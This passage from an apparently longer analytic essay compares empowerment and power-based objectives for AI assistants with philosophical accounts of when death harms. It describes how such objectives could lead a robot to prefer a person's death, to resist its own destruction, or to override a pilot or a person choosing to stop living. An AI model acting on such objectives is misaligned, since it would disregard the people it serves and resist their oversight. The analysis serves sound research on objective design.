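Heitzig and Potham share the aim of protecting people's options but think that empowerment is not clearly connected to what people can achieve, so they replace it with a measure based on goals. Their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, gave a first version, and their 2026 paper derives most of the formulas from axioms.

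A goal in their sense is a set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. For each possible goal, the system estimates the person's capability, C, which is the chance that they would attain the goal if they had it, discounted for delay. If a goal is certain but three steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9, then C is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The person's power, in bits, is

*I = log₂ of the sum of C² over all possible goals*

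Any exponent above 1 satisfies the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham argue for 2. Squaring gives extra weight to goals that a person can attain reliably. If someone can attain any one of sixteen goals with certainty, the sum is 16 and their power is 4 bits, the same as their empowerment. The two measures differ in some other cases. The table assumes that people always choose the best action for their goal, that there is no discount for delay, and that each possible outcome is a separate goal.

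| Situation | Empowerment | Power in Heitzig and Potham's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen outcomes, each available for certain | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Two buttons that light the wrong lamp 10 per cent of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Two actions, each of which is a coin toss between two outcomes of its own | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Eight possible outcomes, one of which is certain whatever the person does | 0 bits | 0 bits |
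| Eight possible outcomes, all equally likely whatever the person does | 0 bits | −3 bits |

The third row shows the effect of squaring. A person who can choose between two coin tosses has the same empowerment as a person who can choose between two certain results, but Heitzig and Potham think the second person has more power.

The last two rows describe anyone whose actions make no difference, including the dead if the model still contains them. Death then scores 0 if what follows is settled, and −3 if eight outcomes are equally likely. Heitzig and Potham prefer the exponent 2 partly because it makes this −3 mirror the +3 of someone with full control over the eight outcomes. This symmetry is reasonable in a measure of control, but strange in a measure of how bad death is for the person who dies, because it implies that your death is worse for you if the weather afterwards is harder to predict.

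Their general framework prevents negative scores by requiring that every state, including the present one, satisfies at least one possible goal. This creates the opposite problem, because a dead person can have some power. For example, the present state satisfies one goal, which adds 1 to the sum, and eight equally likely future states add 8 × (1/8)² = 0.125. The total of 1.125 gives 0.17 bits. The formula counts the chance that a goal comes about, even if other people or luck would bring it about anyway. Empowerment does not, because it counts only what the person's own actions make predictable.

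Heitzig and Potham's measure of power also accounts for people choosing imperfectly. In one of their models, people find it harder to pick what they want from a longer menu, so someone who succeeds 53 per cent of the time with 19 options would succeed 17 per cent of the time with 100. Going from 19 options to 100 lowers that person's power from 2.4 bits to 1.5 but raises their empowerment from 4.2 bits to 6.6. A robot that maximized people's empowerment would therefore overwhelm them with options. It would also carry out an irreversible order immediately, whereas Heitzig and Potham's robot would typically ask for confirmation once before acting if people gave the wrong order one time in ten.

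The next step combines the power of different people:

*P = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI)*

The number ξ controls how much weight the formula gives to the people with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and eight people have 3 bits each. Each contributes 1/8, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If one of them dies and scores 0 bits, that person contributes 1, the sum rises to 1.875, and P falls to −0.91. Giving the seven survivors more power would bring their contributions closer to zero, but the sum would always stay above 1, so no gain to them could fully make up for the death.

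The last step combines the values of P over time in a similar way, so that a very bad period counts for more than an equally good one. The robot then favours actions that lead to higher long-term power, but it does not always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure or the robot's model might be wrong. A death keeps lowering the total only if the model continues to count the person who died.

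These results come from calculations about small invented situations. Heitzig and Potham have left larger tests, including ones with real people, to future work.

### Why designers leave out what people want

All these proposals avoid guessing a particular person's goal. Du and colleagues point out that such guesses can fail when the system has a mistaken model of the person. In one of their examples, a robot that doesn't know which way someone wants to go can still calculate that opening two doors would increase the person's empowerment, while a robot that guessed might open only the wrong one.

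Heitzig and Potham add that people's goals change, that the same behaviour can fit many different goals, and that predictions about them are always uncertain. Their system needs only a list of goals people might have and a model of how someone with each goal would behave. The list could come from general data about people, so the system would not have to collect information about each person's wishes.

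This also makes the option-loss account attractive as a view of death. To work out how much Hilda lost by dying at 25 on a deprivation account, we have to settle how her next thirty years would have gone. On the option-loss account, we need to know only what she could have done, which is often easier to find out. We can also avoid some disputes about what makes a life good, since the account doesn't involve ranking the outcomes.

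Ignoring goals has drawbacks, however. Du and colleagues found that their method helped real users, but they acknowledge that it can't outperform an assistant that already knows the goal. The game companion also relies on the assumption that getting closer to a goal brings the player more options and influence, as *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) makes explicit. This is true of most games, in which players collect weapons and resources as they advance, but not of every aim. A chess player who trades queens to reach a winning endgame has fewer moves available but is closer to what they want.

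Making the list of possible goals also requires judgment. Heitzig and Potham note that the measure can be distorted if the list splits some goals into many more variations than others. If it had ten entries for flavours of ice cream and only one for seeing your daughter, losing access to the ice cream would reduce your measured power far more than losing access to her. As an alternative, they consider starting with no view about a person's goals and gradually giving more weight to the ones the person seems to have. This would help in the daughter example, but it would bring back some of the guessing the approach was meant to avoid.

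### Assistants trained to empower people

Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical outside small models, so researchers who train assistants on it use approximations. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains neural networks on experience to estimate how well a person's actions predict later states, and rewards the assistant for strengthening that connection. Like most of the recent training work, it uses a variant called effective empowerment, which drops the maximum from the definition and measures the information carried by the actions the person actually tends to take.

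With the two buttons, someone who presses them equally often still has an effective empowerment of 0.53 bits, but someone who always presses the left one has 0, because knowing which button they pressed tells us nothing new. A dead person also has 0. Effective empowerment may be a convenient training signal, but it is a poor basis for an account of death, because it implies that a contented person with fixed habits has as little to lose as someone who can do nothing at all.

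In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used the idea to train language models that help people write code. Coding assistants often produce a long block that is mostly right but rests on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that a programmer typing routine code has little effective empowerment, because anyone could predict what comes next. The assistant should write that part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

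To teach this, they took programs that people had written and cut each one at a random point. A language model estimated the probability of each word in the actual continuation, and the assistant learned to produce the longest stretch whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 1/8 and the next five words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The first four together have a probability of 0.32, and adding the fifth lowers it to 0.10, so the assistant should write four words and leave the fifth to the programmer.

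In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, its success rate on coding problems was more than double that of the best alternative. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that people value having as many options as possible, because the training rule uses predictability as a substitute for counting options. The study suggests, more narrowly, that programmers like help that stops before the important choices.

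An assistant that empowers one person can take options away from others, for instance by reserving all the best meeting rooms for a manager. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could clear or block paths by moving boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

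Nobody died in these simulations, but the same objective would give no weight to a bystander's death unless it affected what the user could do. In an earlier version of the work, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained the assistant on the empowerment of both people. This reduced the harm to the bystander, but the user achieved less.

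## Whether the dead score zero or have no score

An objective that gives weight to everyone's options needs a rule for people who have died. It can keep scoring them, presumably at zero, or leave them out. Philosophers faced the same choice when they asked when a death is bad for the person who dies.

### The time at which death is bad

Most misfortunes make you worse off at a particular time. If you catch flu on Monday and develop a fever on Wednesday, you are worse off from Wednesday until you recover than you would have been without the flu. It is harder to say when death made Hilda worse off. She died painlessly in 2008 at the age of 25, was doing well until then, and felt nothing afterwards. This difficulty threatens the harm thesis only if we accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Epicurean presumption, that something isn't bad for you if it never makes you worse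 off than you would otherwise have been.

George Pitcher dates the harm of death to before the death. If you want to finish a book and will die too soon, your desire is already going to fail, and Pitcher suggests that your death makes you worse off now, while you have the desire. This need not mean that your death changes the past. A lottery ticket you buy on Monday can be a losing ticket all week because of Saturday's draw. But the view only works if unfulfilled desires are bad for us, and it dates the misfortune oddly. If Hilda spent the spring of 2008 happily planning her career, Pitcher has to say that her death was already making her worse off then. The view also gives no date for the loss of good things she had never thought of wanting.

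Julian Lamont argues that death harms us at the moment it occurs. He holds that we suffer a deprivation when an event ensures that we will not keep or get some good that was otherwise available, and death can be such an event. The flu is a counterexample. An infection on Monday may ensure that you have a fever on Wednesday, but you feel well on Monday, and it seems wrong to say that you are already worse off.

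Subsequentists say that Hilda is worse off after her death, during the years when she would have been living well. Ben Bradley defends this view, as does Feit (2015) in *Comparative Harm, Creation and Death*. If the dead have a welfare level of zero, Hilda's death makes her 8 units a year worse off until 2033, when her good years would have ended, and then 4 units a year better off until 2038. Her total loss is 180 units, the same as on the life comparative account. Subsequentism also treats death like other deprivations. For example, a parent who sleeps through a daughter's wedding is worse off during the wedding.

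Nagel and Harry Silverstein suggest that death harms us at no definite time. Lamont objects that events have to happen at some time. William Grey replies that only the edges of the period of harm are blurred, as they are when a man goes bald. But a period with blurred edges still comes before, during or after the death, so Grey also has to adopt one of the other answers, and he adopts subsequentism.

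Fred Feldman instead rejects the presumption. If Hilda's lifetime welfare level is lower than it would have been, that is timelessly true, just like the fact that 6 is less than 7. Jens Johansson named this view atemporalism. It suits deprivation accounts because the life comparative formula compares totals for whole lives and doesn't depend on how Hilda was faring in 2020. Feit, however, finds it unattractive that death could only be a dateless harm.

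### The argument for zero

Subsequentists need to know Hilda's welfare level in 2020, because they subtract it from the level she would have had if she had lived. The problem of the subject is that by 2020 there may be no Hilda to have a welfare level. Luper reports that most theorists reject subsequentism for this reason.

Saying that Hilda still exists as a corpse doesn't solve the problem. Her corpse might rot away before 2020, or the accident that killed her might not leave one, and whether she was worse off in 2020 shouldn't depend on how well her body was preserved. Silverstein and Nagel appeal to eternalism, the view that past and future things are as real as present ones. On this view, we can still refer to Socrates and truly say that he lacks joy. Bradley goes further and holds that people can have properties of their own at times when they no longer exist. He adds that a living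 person can be at zero just because nothing is good or bad for them at the time, and nothing is good or bad for the dead either.

Feit accepts that the dead have no such properties. *Well-Being without Being?* (Carlson and Johansson 2017) sets out his argument before criticizing it. Suppose Greg is alive but feels nothing now. According to Feit, Greg's welfare level is zero because he is neither pleased nor in pain. Michael Jackson, who died in 2009, is also neither pleased nor in pain now, so Feit concludes that his level must be zero too.

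You might object that nothing can be true of Jackson if he doesn't exist. Feit answers with a distinction he takes from Kit Fine. A claim is true *at* a possible world if it describes that world correctly, and true *in* that world if it also exists there. "Hilda is not in pain" correctly describes a world in which Hilda was never born, even if nobody there could make a claim about her. Feit therefore thinks people would have had a level of zero if they had never existed. So if Nora's life is miserable, coming into existence was bad for her, because her level would otherwise have been zero.

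A variation on the wedding case also supports the idea that the dead are at zero. Suppose the party lasts from two o'clock until six, and the sedated parent dies at four without waking. If sleepers are at zero and the dead have no level, the parent is worse off only from two until four, even though they miss the party until six. It is more natural to say that the parent was worse off until six.

### Why the dead may have no level

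According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, a corpse, like a shoe, has no welfare level, whereas a sleeper has a welfare level of zero.

Carlson and Johansson similarly argue that Feit's conclusion about Greg may depend on Greg's existence. Perhaps someone is at zero if they exist and feel neither pleasure nor pain. Feit can't assume that existence is unnecessary, because that is the point in dispute.

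They also compare welfare with other scales. Jackson has no money now and no debts. If he therefore had zero wealth, he would be poorer than most people in the United States and richer than some, which is absurd, so he has no place on the wealth scale. Popularity is a better case for Feit, since a dead person whom nobody likes or dislikes may well have zero popularity. But popularity depends on other people's attitudes, whereas welfare depends at least partly on what the person is like.

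Shoes are another problem, because they never feel pleasure or pain either. Feit thinks it would be only a minor drawback to say that shoes have a welfare level of zero. Alternatively, he suggests that only things that could have fared well or badly at some time can be at zero. Carlson and Johansson reply that hedonists should think a person's present level depends entirely on their present mental states. Neither Jackson nor the shoe has any, so a hedonist can't put Jackson at zero and deny that the shoe has a level.

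Objective list theories pose the most serious problem for Feit. If friendship and knowledge are on the list, someone who has neither may be faring badly, and so have a level below zero. The dead have neither, so Feit's reasoning seems to imply that they are faring badly too. If their level were −1 unit a year forever, every death would be an unlimited loss. Feit could say that only someone who exists can be friendless in the relevant sense, but then it is hard to see why someone who doesn't exist can be painless in the relevant sense. An anonymous referee suggested that a level below zero requires something worse than a lack of friends, such as having enemies. Carlson and Johansson are unconvinced, because many people think that a life spent entirely in a coma is bad.

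These objections make it doubtful that the dead have a welfare level of zero, but they barely weaken the harm thesis. Hilda's lifetime welfare level was 150 when she died, and it stays at 150 whether we add a zero for every later year or add nothing, so the size of her loss is the same. An atemporalist can also say that the parent missed four hours of the party without saying how the parent was faring at five o'clock. The choice between zero and no level matters for deciding when the loss occurs, and for any calculation in which adding a zero changes the result.

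### What a reward maximizer assumes about its own death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied this choice for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI can't run on any real computer, but researchers use it to prove general results. At each step, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward, together called a percept. It chooses its actions to maximize its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

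In AIXI's models of the world, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, there is a 0.1 probability that no percept arrives. The agent chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so if none arrives, it never acts again. Martin and colleagues therefore interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's probability of dying at that step.

They also model death as an absorbing state in which the agent receives the same percept forever. They prove that if the reward in that state is 0, every way of acting has the same value in both models. So an agent that expects no rewards after death behaves as if it expected a reward of zero at every later step, even though nobody wrote that zero into its objective.

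Two further theorems show why this matters. If no reward is ever negative, and the agent has some option with a value above zero, it will avoid any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. For example, an agent choosing between a future with a reward of 0.6 per step, a future with 0.3 per step, and death ranks them in that order. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the two futures give −0.4 and −0.7 per step, death is still worth 0, and the agent prefers death to both.

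Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. It does here because the zero for death is implicit and isn't lowered with the other rewards. If the designers added an explicit death state and lowered its reward to −1 as well, the agent would return to its original ranking.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it could, before it became more dangerous. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to destroy itself.

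An agent's behaviour also depends on how likely it thinks death is, and it can't learn from its own death. Suppose an agent starts by thinking it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one where it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step. If it survives 20 steps, it will put the probability of the dangerous world at only about 11 per cent, because the chance of surviving that long there is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. It will reach the same conclusion even if it is in the dangerous world and has been lucky. Martin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability AIXI gives to dying on the path it takes falls towards zero, however dangerous that path is. AIXI can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, as long as it has never jumped and survived.

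### Missing predictions without death

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that the missing probability has to represent death. AIXI combines the predictions of many programs, and some of these may stop making predictions, so the missing probability could instead represent ignorance about what happens next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of death.

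On this reading, a cautious agent might assume that the worst possible rewards follow whenever its predictions stop. If the worst possible reward is 0, the result is the same as before. But in one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the worst possible reward is 1. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50 per cent chance that the interaction stops before the agent receives the reward. Rewards count for half their value at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on.

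If stopping means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent should take the safe action. If stopping means that the agent doesn't know what comes next, it can count on at least 1 at each later step, which raises the value of the risky action to 4/3. The agent should then take the risk, even though its probabilities are the same.

Designers who treat stopping as death have to decide what value to give a history that stops. Under the usual formula, its value is the rewards received so far, but Wyeth and Hutter's version allows other values.

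### Keeping or dropping dead people in a measure of power

In a plain sum of rewards, scoring the dead at zero has the same effect as leaving them out, but this isn't true of Heitzig and Potham's measure of a group's power. With ξ equal to 1, the measure is minus the logarithm of a total to which each person adds 2^(−I), where I is their score in bits. Someone with 0 bits adds 1 to that total, so including them is very different from leaving them out.

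Suppose two people have 2 bits each. Each adds 1/4 to the sum, so the total is 1/2 and the pair's power is 1. If one of them dies and stays in the sum at 0 bits, the total rises to 1.25 and power falls to −0.32. If the designer removes the dead person from the sum, the total falls to 1/4 and power rises to 2. To reach a power of 2 with both people alive, the robot would have to raise each of them from 2 bits to 3.

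The same thing can happen over time. The long-term score adds 2^(−P) for every step, where P is the group's power at that step, and again takes minus the logarithm. Suppose one person has 2 bits at every step of a very long life, the robot's discount factor is 0.99, and the other parameters are 1. The steps' weights then total 100, so the sum is 100 × 1/4 = 25 and the score is about −4.6. If the person is dead from the start and the model treats death as an absorbing state, the sum is 100 × 1 and the score is about −6.6. If it treats death as a terminal state, only one step counts, so the sum is 1 and the score is 0.

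| | Power of two people with 2 bits each | Long-term score for one person with 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 1 | −4.6 |
| One person dies, and the model keeps scoring them at 0 bits | −0.32 | −6.6 |
| One person dies, and the model drops them or stops | 2 | 0 |

If the model drops the dead or stops when they die, the robot will therefore rank the death above the life. In the one-person case, this holds unless the person has more than about 6.6 bits of power, which means being able to attain any one of more than 100 goals with certainty. The threshold is the same whether the person would have lived for one more step or for thousands.

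Heitzig and Potham point out that −2^(−P) can serve as the robot's reward at each step. That reward is always negative, and under that condition Martin and colleagues' agents seek their own death. This robot would instead seek the death of the person it is supposed to help.

The result also follows from one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms. They want the measure to focus on people who lack power, so they require that adding an all-powerful person not change the group's score. Leaving a dead person out of the sum therefore has the same effect as scoring them as all-powerful.

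Heitzig and Potham don't give a rule for people who die. Their sum runs over a fixed set of people, so on the most literal reading it still includes the dead, which is the safer choice. But their main model has terminal states, and a model with a single user would naturally end when that user dies. In an appendix, they treat the robot's destruction as an absorbing state, in which the person's reduced power goes on counting forever. This gives the robot a reason to prevent its own destruction. If destruction were a terminal state instead, the robot would usually have a reason to bring it about.

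They also consider calculating each person's long-term power first and then combining the results across people. The robot could then discount each person's future at a rate based on their life expectancy. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the score of someone with 2 bits from −4.6 to −1.3, because later steps count for less. If the robot updated the factor whenever its own actions shortened someone's life, it would score the shorter life as an improvement.

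Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics, and about who counts as human, to arise in very large settings. But whom to count already matters when there are only two people.

One fix is to add 1 for each person at each step, so that each person contributes 1 − 2^(−I) to the robot's reward. With the parameters above, a living person with 2 bits would contribute 0.75 and a dead person with 0 bits would contribute 0, so it would no longer matter whether the model kept the dead, dropped them or stopped. But the measure would then violate the axiom about all-powerful people, and the robot would have a reason to increase the number of people.

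### When the dead keep some power

All these figures assume that a dead person has 0 bits. But the dead can have some power if other people bring about their goals, and the amount is not always small. Suppose that four of the goals on a man's list are met after his death, such as his daughter graduating and his brother paying off the mortgage. He then has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as much as a living person who can choose any one of four goals. If he had 2 bits before he died, his death would cause no loss on this measure.

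A variant in the paper's appendix makes this worse. It avoids the need for a list of goals by counting every possible continuation of events as a goal. In an absorbing state, there is only one continuation of each length, and each is certain to happen. If the discount factor for a person's goals is 0.99, a dead person in such a state has about 5.7 bits of power. A living person who chooses between two possible next states at every step, and gets the chosen one 60 per cent of the time, has only about 1.8 bits and so would gain power by dying.

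### Death as a state of disorder

An objective called maximum occupancy rewards an agent for keeping its future actions and the resulting states as varied as possible, as measured by entropy. In experiments, these agents avoid death because researchers model it as a state the agent can't leave, with zero entropy.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that this is a modelling assumption, plausible only in toy worlds. A living body keeps itself within a narrow range of conditions, but when it dies, it breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy. Suppose an agent chooses evenly among four actions whose results are certain, which gives 2 bits of variety a step. After its death, its remains could change in any of sixteen equally likely ways at each step, which gives 4 bits. If variety of actions and variety of states count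 equally, the agent should prefer to be dead. Kiefer concludes that death ought to attract such agents unless their model already separates the agent from its environment.

The objection is weaker when only the variety of actions counts, which is the default in the main experiments on maximum occupancy. Dead agents do nothing, so they score zero however much their remains change. The objection is also weaker against empowerment, which stays at zero after death however much the world changes. But in both cases the zero depends on how the person who builds the model decides which changes in the world count as the agent's actions, and on their deciding that none do after death.

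## Whether death can be better than living on

If death scores zero, it is better than living on only when the life ahead would score below zero. Deprivation accounts allow negative scores, but plain empowerment does not.

On the life comparative account, death benefits anyone whose remaining years would have held more bad than good, as in the version of Hilda's case in which dying spares her 25 terrible years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is true of many deaths. The time-relative interest account sometimes favours death where the life comparative account does not, because it discounts later good years to which the person has weaker psychological ties. Suppose someone faces a year worth −10, to which their ties have strength 1, followed by good years worth 30 in total, to which their ties have strength 0.2. Living on is worth −10 + 30 = 20 on the life comparative account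 and −10 + 6 = −4 on the time-relative interest account.

Such results support only limited conclusions. The life comparative account compares death with the life the person would actually have led, which may be much better than the life they expect while in pain or despair. It also compares only two outcomes at a time. Dying may be better for a patient than living on in untreated pain but far worse than living on with the pain under control, in which case the patient needs treatment. Even when death would be better for someone, that does not entitle anyone else to bring it about, since the wrong of killing may not depend on the victim's loss.

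### Nagel's weight for experience

Nagel thought life could be worth living even when the bad in it outweighs the good. In the later printing of *Death*, he writes that if we set aside everything in a person's experience that makes their life better or worse, what remains, experience itself, is "emphatically positive". For example, if the contents of a year come to −4 and experience itself is worth 5, the year is worth 1, and dying before that year is a loss.

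The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Nagel to mean that experience outweighs any evils that come with it, so living on is always better if you will be conscious. It objects that people choose sedation before surgery. If being conscious were worth more than any pain, these patients would be giving up something good and getting nothing in return. Even though they will wake up afterwards, the hours of surgery would still have been good on this view, and they would have had some reason to stay awake for them. If some hours are worse than no experience, a future made up entirely of such hours is worse than no future.

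This is a good argument against the extreme view, but Nagel may not have held that view. In both printings of the essay, he allows that enough particular evils can "perhaps outweigh" the general goods of being alive, and the passage about positive weight is missing from the original 1970 printing. He also remarks that missing a possible future might be good fortune if that future was bad. On a milder reading, experience has a limited positive weight, so life's contents must be worse before death is better than living on, but they can still be bad enough. With a weight of 5, a year whose contents come to −4 is worth living and a year whose contents come to −8 is not. The sedation case does not count against this view, though it is hard to see how anyone could work out the weight.

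### Why empowerment never ranks death first

Empowerment can't fall below 0 bits, which is also the score for death. Someone in agony who has two choices that work, such as which of two people to call to the bedside, has 1 bit. Scored once a year, ten years of this add up to 10 bits, while death adds up to 0, so an objective that maximizes empowerment ranks living on above death however bad the agony is. The invented figures below compare this result with two ways of measuring welfare.

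| One year of... | Welfare from its contents | Welfare if experience itself adds 5 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agony, with two choices that work | −8 | −3 | 1 bit |
| Misery, with sixteen choices that work | −4 | 1 | 4 bits |
| Complete paralysis, with enjoyable music | 4 | 9 | 0 bits |
| Being dead | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

If only the contents of experience count, death is better than the life of agony and the life of misery. If experience itself adds 5, death is better only than the life of agony. Measured by empowerment, death is not better than any of the three lives, and it ties only with the one most people would call the best.

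A defender of the option-loss account might reply that severe pain takes away options by stopping people from thinking clearly. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power can reflect this, since it allows for people choosing badly. Suppose a patient has two possible goals for the future, and the present state satisfies a third. If the patient chooses reliably, their power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If pain makes them choose at random, each future goal has a one in two chance, and their power falls to log₂ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.58 bits, which is still above zero. The drop also doesn't depend on how much the pain hurts, so an equally distracting pleasure would lower their power just as much.

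Designers could subtract a constant, say 2 bits, from every year of life. The agony in the table would then score −1, but so would a happy year with only two choices, and agony with sixteen choices would score 2. The subtraction would rank death above some good lives and below some terrible ones. Negative scores would also be dangerous, because a system that scores a person's remaining years below zero has a reason to shorten them.

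The sedation case is an even greater problem for empowerment than for Nagel. Suppose an operation takes three hours, and the patient's later life will be the same whether or not they are awake for it. If awake, they could make one of two signals each hour, which gives them 1 bit an hour, while under sedation they have none. A system that added up the patient's bits would rank staying awake above sedation, and a longer horizon would not change this, because the later years are the same either way.

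The floor at zero has one advantage as a design rule. A system that could rank a person's death above their life would have to assess whether the life was worth living, and a mistake in favour of death could not be undone. A system that keeps scoring the dead at zero, and never scores the living lower, can't make that mistake. This is a reason to be cautious when building machines, but it isn't evidence that a life of agony is better than death for the person living it.

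### Endless life and categorical desires

The lives discussed so far that might be worse than death are full of pain. Nagel and Bernard Williams disagreed about whether even a healthy life would eventually become bad if it never ended.

Nagel saw no point at which more life stops being worth having, and he did not think it was a comfort that everyone dies. If we were all going to die after six months of physical agony, the agony would be just as unpleasant even though it was inevitable. If people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy, so perhaps it already is one, just a more common one. Nagel worried that a limit that is normal for a species might not be a misfortune, as blindness is not a misfortune for a mole. He answered that a mole can't appreciate sight, whereas we already know the goods that death takes from us.

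One difficulty is that we miss out on many goods without being harmed. Most of us would have better lives if we were geniuses, but few people think that not being a genius harms them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Draper's suggestion that missing a good is harmless when we were very unlikely to get it. If so, a woman who dies at 80 may be harmed by losing the ten years she might well have had, but not by missing out on eternal life.

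Williams agreed that many deaths are misfortunes but thought that never dying would be intolerable. His argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which aren't conditional on our being alive and so give us a reason to go on living. A father's wish for his daughter to do well is one example. Williams thought these desires also give our lives meaning and make up much of our character. He argued that anyone who lived long enough would eventually lose them and become oppressively bored.

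Williams argued that acquiring new categorical desires would not make an endless life worth wanting. For such a life to be worth wanting, it must clearly be me who lives it, and it must be suitably related to the aims that now make me want to go on. If I replaced all my categorical desires, the person living in the distant future would have a different character and care about different things, so at least one of these conditions would fail.

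Williams's two conditions do not show that the distant life would be bad, because in McMahan's formula weak ties to a good future shrink its value towards zero but never make it negative. If in a thousand years I will be cheerfully absorbed in things I now care nothing about, that life may be worth little to me today, but dying first is not better. Only the boredom could make death better, and Nagel, Jonathan Glover and John Martin Fischer all denied that boredom is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many of us would welcome a gradual change in our interests and much prefer it to annihilation. This seems right, since people already give up most of what they wanted at fifteen, and few regard the change as a kind of death.

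Suppose Williams was nevertheless right about the boredom. Someone lives 500 years worth 8 units each, for a total of 4,000, and every later year is worth −1. After another 4,000 years the total is zero, and it keeps falling forever. On the life comparative account, the best time for this person to die is at the end of the 500 good years. But if −1 measures only the contents of the boring years, and experience itself adds 5 to each, those years are worth 4 each and it is never better to die. Even if Williams is right, the example supports letting people stop living when they have had enough, rather than setting a fixed limit on how long they live.

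### What an empowerment maximizer would do after 500 good years

A discussion of empowerment as a goal for advanced AI raised the question of whether an AI would let people stop living. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) argues that a safe AI can simply empower us, without a detailed model of our values, because whatever we want in the long run, we will first need things like knowledge, health and wealth. For a wide class of values, as the discount factor approaches 1, a plan that maximizes a person's power becomes nearly the same as one that maximizes what they value.

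A commenter called JenniferRM asked how the AI would react if, after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, they decided that this universe was not for them and tried to reduce their own empowerment to zero.

Cannell replied that an AI optimizing solely for your empowerment "would not want you to ever give up". But if the AI had already made you powerful enough, its wishes might no longer matter. An AI trying to empower all of humanity might accept some suicides, because they would lower humanity's total empowerment only slightly.

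The first part of the answer is what the formula implies. Under the second, you are free to stop only if you can overrule the AI, and JenniferRM objected that if you have to overpower or negotiate with the system to get something you might validly want, the design has failed. The objection applies beyond death, because the AI would also oppose any choice that left you slightly less empowered than you could have been. Cannell answered that you would not need to negotiate for power, since the AI would be trying to give you more of it. That is true, but JenniferRM was asking to be allowed to have less. The third part permits the death only because one person's options are a small share of the total. It does not consider whether dying is good or bad for that person, and it would not apply if the AI were looking after only a few people.

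A second critic, Zhao, in *All of Stephen Zhao's Comments + Replies*, thought the case revealed a general problem. People often want to commit themselves to something even when this reduces their options. Tourists do this when they board a submarine, and environmentalists do it when they let others tie them to a tree. Zhao also pointed to an experiment by Du and colleagues with a simulated lunar lander. When they gave human empowerment too much weight, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, because landing would have reduced the pilot's options.

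Cannell blamed the weight in that experiment and the shortness of the game. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work to do on the surface, landing would be the empowering choice. This defence is fair for the lander and for submarine trips, which Cannell described as trading money for experience and social standing. It does not work for death, because no options come afterwards to make up for the ones lost.

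Cannell then argued that preventing suicide is the right result. He said that an AI following coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want on full reflection, would prevent it too, so this case is evidence in favour of empowerment. He gave four reasons.

The first reason is the case of Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a benign tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the accident, Bob would want the AI to prevent it, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. Cannell thinks most suicidal people, perhaps nearly all, would choose to be rid of their suffering without dying if they believed they could. This is the best of the four reasons, and it is a strong case for treating suicidal people and keeping them safe. But it relies on there being a cure, so it does not apply to a patient whose agony nobody can relieve, or to JenniferRM's example, in which nothing has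 gone wrong with the person's brain.

Cannell's second reason concerns the different ways Bob's life might have gone. The suicidal Bobs prefer worlds in which they do not exist, and the happy Bobs prefer worlds in which they do. An AI could satisfy both by making the happy versions more common and the suicidal ones rarer, without killing anybody. This is a reason to prevent the accident, but it doesn't help decide what to do for a Bob who is already suffering, when it is too late to make him one of the happy ones.

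The third reason is that better foresight would make us discount the future less, which would bring what we want closer to empowerment. For someone whose future is bad, though, discounting less has the opposite effect. If every step of a very long future is worth −1, the whole is worth −10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and −100 with a factor of 0.99. Looking further ahead makes a bad future count for more, and the person won't necessarily want more power over it.

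The fourth reason is that most people want others not to kill themselves, and these preferences would outweigh the wishes of the few. This may well be true, but other people's preferences don't settle whether death can be better for the person who dies. Zhao replied that euthanasia is legal in several countries, where the wish to die is even socially accepted, and that euthanasia is the moral choice in some situations. These laws don't prove that the people who use them are better off, but they make it hard to assume that everyone would agree with Cannell on reflection.

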